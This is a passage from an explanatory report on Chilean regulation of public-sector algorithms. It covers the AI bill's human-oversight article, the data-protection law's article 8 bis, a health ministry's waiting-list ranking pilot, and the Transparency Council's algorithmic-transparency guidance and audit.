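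It is unclear what the body would have to explain. If the Agency accepts a general description of the scoring model, Rosa will learn that the model uses household income, but not that it included her son's income. If the Agency requires an explanation of the individual decision, she will find the error.

The AI bill would add little that Rosa could use herself. If the government classed benefit scoring as high-risk, article 8 would require trained people to oversee the system. That duty concerns the system's design and does not by itself entitle an applicant to a new decision.

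She would also need to know that an algorithm was involved, which may be difficult. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026) describes a Transparency Council review that found gaps in the information available about central government systems that influence access to subsidies, benefits and public services. Until article 8 bis applies, Rosa would have to rely mainly on general administrative law, which already requires public bodies to give reasons for decisions that affect people's rights.

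### His views on the AI bill

Contreras seems to have made no separate public statement on the AI bill, either in the press or before Congress. His known views on it come from the joint article on human oversight, which discusses the original text of 7 May 2024. The bill was then in its first stage in Congress and has since moved to the Senate, so the article's comments may not fit the current wording. He and his co-authors warned that the text could change before the article came out.

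They mainly observe that the bill is less specific than the AI Act about how human oversight should work, though they do not reject the bill or its European model. Article 8 requires "technically trained" overseers and measures in proportion to the risk, but it does not detail what those people must be able to do, as the AI Act does. The bill also leaves the science ministry to list high-risk systems in a later regulation, on a proposal from an advisory council. This would make the list easier to update, but nobody could tell from the statute alone whether a system like the one in Rosa's case was covered.

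Other critics think the bill is too close to the European model. The first criticism in vLex's *Proyecto de Ley sobre Inteligencia Artificial*, which also discusses the May 2024 text, is that European rules, designed for places with a very different socioeconomic level, may be hard to apply in Chile. Libertad y Desarrollo's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), a paper from a Chilean free-market think tank, puts more weight on growth. It favours regulation that helps the country gain from AI's productivity while promoting ethical use and data protection.

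There is, however, a good argument for Chilean rules that resemble those of other countries. Centro de Políticas Públicas UC's *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025) calls for rules that can work alongside foreign ones and share some common standards, which is easier if they are similar. It also warns that bills left under discussion without consensus create legal uncertainty and leave people unprotected. Chile also did not begin with a borrowed statute. Gutiérrez and Hurtado (2026), in *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe*, report that Chile took the opposite route to Peru, which legislated first and put off its national strategy and ethical guidelines.

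The complaints about copying and vagueness support different changes. A critic worried about cost would want fewer or lighter duties, while Azuaje Pirela and colleagues give reasons to spell the duties out. Their argument seems the stronger one on human oversight, because an organisation can meet a vague duty just by naming someone as the overseer, and a careful organisation still has to guess how many trained staff it needs.

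## What did he find when he examined a government health algorithm?

Contreras Vásquez and Karina Soto Maturana, a lawyer at the consultancy DataCompliance, set out to assess an algorithm for ordering hospital waiting lists. A public register listed it as in use by Chile's health ministry since 2019. In their December 2025 article, they concluded that the ministry had only tried it out, for less than a year, and no longer used it. They could establish this only by filing requests for information.

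The article's author note also gives details of Contreras's education missing from his record: a first degree in law and a master's in government and society from Universidad Alberto Hurtado, and a master's in law specialising in international human rights.

### The waiting list

Under the GES scheme, Chilean law guarantees access, timely care, financial protection and quality for 87 health problems. Patients with other conditions join a separate list without those guarantees. In 2025 that list held 2,464,738 delayed medical and dental consultations, with a median wait of eight months, according to *Listas de Espera quirúrgica No GES* (2026) by the Centro de Políticas Públicas e Innovación en Salud.

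In 2017 the ministry convened a medical commission to look into the deaths of patients who had been waiting for a specialist or an operation. Ministry planners used its advice, and an analysis of those deaths, to propose a model that would give each patient a risk score. Patients with higher scores would rank higher in the queue.

### How the model ranked patients

The proposal had eight main criteria:

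| Criterion | What counted |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | High-risk groups, such as malignant tumours, liver disease, cardiovascular disease and self-inflicted injuries |
| Age and gender | Ranges that varied by disease; tumours had priority in men and women aged 20 to 45 |
| Chronic illness | Conditions such as diabetes, hypertension, and heart or kidney failure |
| Hospital stays | Number of earlier admissions |
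| Referrals | Number of entries on the non-GES list |
| GES condition | Whether the patient also had a guaranteed condition |
| Medicines | Three or more |
| Time waited | From joining the list to a cut-off date, or to the patient's death |

The last definition is better suited to studying past deaths than to managing a current waiting list. The proposal also mentioned emergency visits, social factors and quality of life.

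Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana do not report the weight of each criterion, so readers can't tell whether, for example, a long wait counted for more than diabetes. The ministry's 2017 report referred to Chilean and foreign models for setting priorities but did not name them.

The ranking was meant to support doctors, who still set the priorities. They could see the ordered lists on Sigte, the ministry's web platform for managing waiting times. The commission advised updating the criteria every fifteen days while the system remained semi-automated, and the ministry planned to automate the algorithm within thirty days.

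The ministry also planned to link Sigte to the civil registry to check identities and remove patients who had died. A mismatch could have halted a patient's care until someone corrected it, which might have affected them more than any score. The study does not establish whether the ministry built this link.

### The standard and the evidence

The authors asked whether the model was an automated decision system and where it fell short on transparency, but they did not score it against a checklist. They took their working definition of transparency from Ramon Sangüesa. It covers the data, the method, who uses the data and for what purpose.

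The study tested the ministry's conduct against a legal standard drawn from article 8 bis of the reformed data-protection law and the Transparency Council's recommendations on algorithmic transparency. Both list the same safeguards for the person affected, and both date from 2024, about five years after the trial ended. A poor result therefore doesn't mean that the ministry broke the law at the time.

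The evidence was limited to three public documents (the 2017 report on the model, a 2018 national plan on waiting times and the ministry's management report for 2018) and official replies to information requests from 2021 and 2023. The authors had no patient files or source code to examine.

### The ministry's account

The ministry presented the system on 4 February 2019 and named four health services that would use it, three in Santiago and one covering Valparaíso and San Antonio. The ministry promised to make the information available nationally within months but never did.

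In 2021 the ministry's undersecretariat for healthcare networks said in reply to an information request that it had no algorithm. Asked again on 2 September 2023, it answered on 22 November that it used no mathematical algorithm and so had no information to provide. It described the earlier model as an exploratory exercise, run from late 2018 to late 2019, which hospitals did not have to follow. The authors concluded from this that the model had been a pilot.

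The dates do not fit together well. The paper cites the 2017 report for a launch in January 2018, almost a year before the start date the undersecretariat gave. GobLab, a laboratory at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, runs the register that listed the model as current. By March 2025, GobLab had counted 127 algorithms across the Chilean state, 29 of them in health.

The ministry's report for 2018 recorded a fall in the average wait for surgery from 483 days in March to 385 in December, but it did not describe the algorithm or assess its effects. If the trial began only in late 2018, it can explain little of that fall. The authors found no data for judging whether the model worked.

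### Results and recommendations

Set against the standard, the findings look like this:

| Requirement | What the study established |
|---|---|
| Notice that the system is in use | The ministry announced it, but its end came to light only through information requests |
| Data used | The eight criteria were public |
| How it reaches a result | Public in outline, with no weights reported |
| Evaluation | None found |
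| Human intervention | Doctors decided, with the ranking as support |
| Explanation, hearing and review | No procedure reported |

The model does best on human intervention, though only on paper. The study has no data on how often doctors departed from the ranking, so it can't show whether they exercised real judgement.

Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana want even pilots to meet basic standards of public disclosure. They also want GobLab to mark the algorithm as no longer in use. They cite with approval a British parliamentary committee's proposal for a public, up-to-date list of government algorithms with significant effects, including planned ones. Such a list would have helped here only if someone had also recorded when each trial ended.

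They also report that Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues object to relying on explanations in medicine, arguing that current methods can describe how a medical AI system works in general but are unreliable for individual decisions. The objection is weaker here because the Chilean model seems to have been a score built from listed criteria, so the ministry could probably have shown a patient how the score added up.

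### Does article 8 bis apply to the state?

The study's most important legal conclusion is that public bodies, in health and elsewhere, have no specific duty under the reformed law to explain automated decisions or let people object to them. Article 21 lists the provisions that apply to public bodies, and the list omits article 8 bis, which contains those duties.

If they are right, Rosa, the applicant in the invented housing case, could not use article 8 bis against the public body that refused her. She would have to rely on her ordinary right of access to her data and on general administrative law. A court might hesitate to accept this, because public bodies would normally use one of the grounds in article 8 bis, authorisation by statute. But the omission is plain in the text, and Congress could correct it more reliably than a court.

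The authors ask whether two other duties, privacy by design (article 14 quáter) and impact assessment (article 15 ter), might cover systems like this one. The list they quote from article 21 includes article 14 quáter but not article 15 ter.

They are less consistent about what counts as an automated decision. They argue that the pilot could qualify even though doctors took part, because Chile's legislators dropped the word "solely". But they also write that a decision is automated when it excludes any human influence, a definition that would rule the pilot out and fits the statute less well.

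They conclude that the current method is not an automated decision system. Health professionals check each referral when it arrives, and a specialist checks it again at the appointment. The ministry's general criteria put patients with a health priority first, then those with a GES entitlement, then children in the care of the national service for minors. Software has applied some of these criteria since 2021, so the conclusion depends on how much the professionals decide themselves.

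### What could a patient find out?

During the trial, a patient who found the right documents could have learnt what the model was for and which facts raised a score. The published material did not include the patient's own score, how much each fact counted, or whether their doctor had followed the ranking.

Patients already have a right to see their data, and the reformed law adds a right to know where the data came from, why and for how long the institution uses it, and who receives it. In health care, according to the authors, access means a copy of the clinical record. The copy could reveal a wrong diagnosis or a missing hospital stay, but it wouldn't explain why another patient was given priority.

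Some patients may first need to know whether they are still on the waiting list, and publishing an algorithm's criteria does little for those whose entries have disappeared. The Consejo para la Transparencia (2025) reports that the ministry disclosed the removal of more than 300,000 waiting-list records at Hospital Sótero del Río in mid-2023.

### The Transparency Council's guidance

In its recommendations, the Consejo para la Transparencia (2024) gives the ranking of waiting lists as an example of a system that public bodies should disclose. It asks them to publish which systems they use, in which services, and how each one works, and to update this information monthly. The description of how a system works should include the type of model, the effect of the main variables, the kinds of personal data used and any impact assessments. These recommendations are more detailed than the standard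 in the study, and under them the missing weights and evaluation would both count as gaps.

However, the recommendations expressly exclude pilots. Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana think the Council's standard would apply to the ministry's trial, but under the Council's own definition it would not. Their case for publicity is still good, since a trial that influences real patients' places in a queue can harm them as much as a finished system can. But it is an argument for changing the guidance, and they do not present it as one.

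They also describe the recommendations as substantially similar to article 8 bis, but the similarity is mostly in the wording. The Council asks a body to state whether its complaints channel lets people obtain an explanation, human intervention or a review, but does not ask it to create such a channel. A body could therefore answer "no" and still follow the recommendation.

However, the Council's definition of a system is broader than the one the paper applies to current practice. It covers any computer system that helps or supports an official's decision, including simple sequential programs. The ministry's computerised criteria might therefore qualify even though professionals make the final choice.

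The Consejo para la Transparencia's guide to the recommendations (2025) kept the exclusion of pilots and confirmed that adoption is voluntary and can be gradual. It also repeated that technical complexity is not a legal ground for secrecy. A body can still refuse disclosure for other reasons, such as protecting its inspections, and the Council has upheld the tax authority's refusal to reveal how it selects taxpayers for scrutiny. At the guide's launch, the Council's president, Natalia González, said that citizens have a right to know what data the state uses, how it reaches decisions and how to challenge them (Radio Nuevo Mundo, *Consejo para la Transparencia lanza guía para fortalecer la transparencia*, 2025), but voluntary guidance cannot secure that right.

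### The Council's own check

The Council later asked the ministry about the same algorithm. On 16 September 2025, without identifying itself, it sent information requests to eighteen public bodies, according to Consejo para la Transparencia's *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026). The two health undersecretariats received questions about three systems, including the waiting-list model. Each passed all or part of its request to the other, and one replied after the legal deadline. Both said they had no automated or semi-automated decision systems.

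Their answers support the study's main finding, although they again rely on the ministry's own account. The Council had chosen its sample partly from GobLab's register, so it may have asked about the model only because of the outdated entry there.

Other replies suggest that public bodies disagree about what they need to report. Hospital del Salvador uses a program called Laura to manage waiting lists and contact patients. The Council treats Laura as a decision system in its guide, but the hospital replied that Laura was not one.

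Other public bodies also kept poor records. Ten of the eighteen bodies reported a total of fourteen systems, but only four had any results, progress or audit reports. The science undersecretariat had no documents about one of its systems, which it attributed to a ministerial team that left office in March 2022.

Disclosure under the guidance was also rare. By late September 2025, ten bodies had opened the recommended section on their transparency pages, and three of them described a system there. Neither health undersecretariat was among the ten. When the Council published these results in May 2026, it was still using its 2024 recommendations as the standard.
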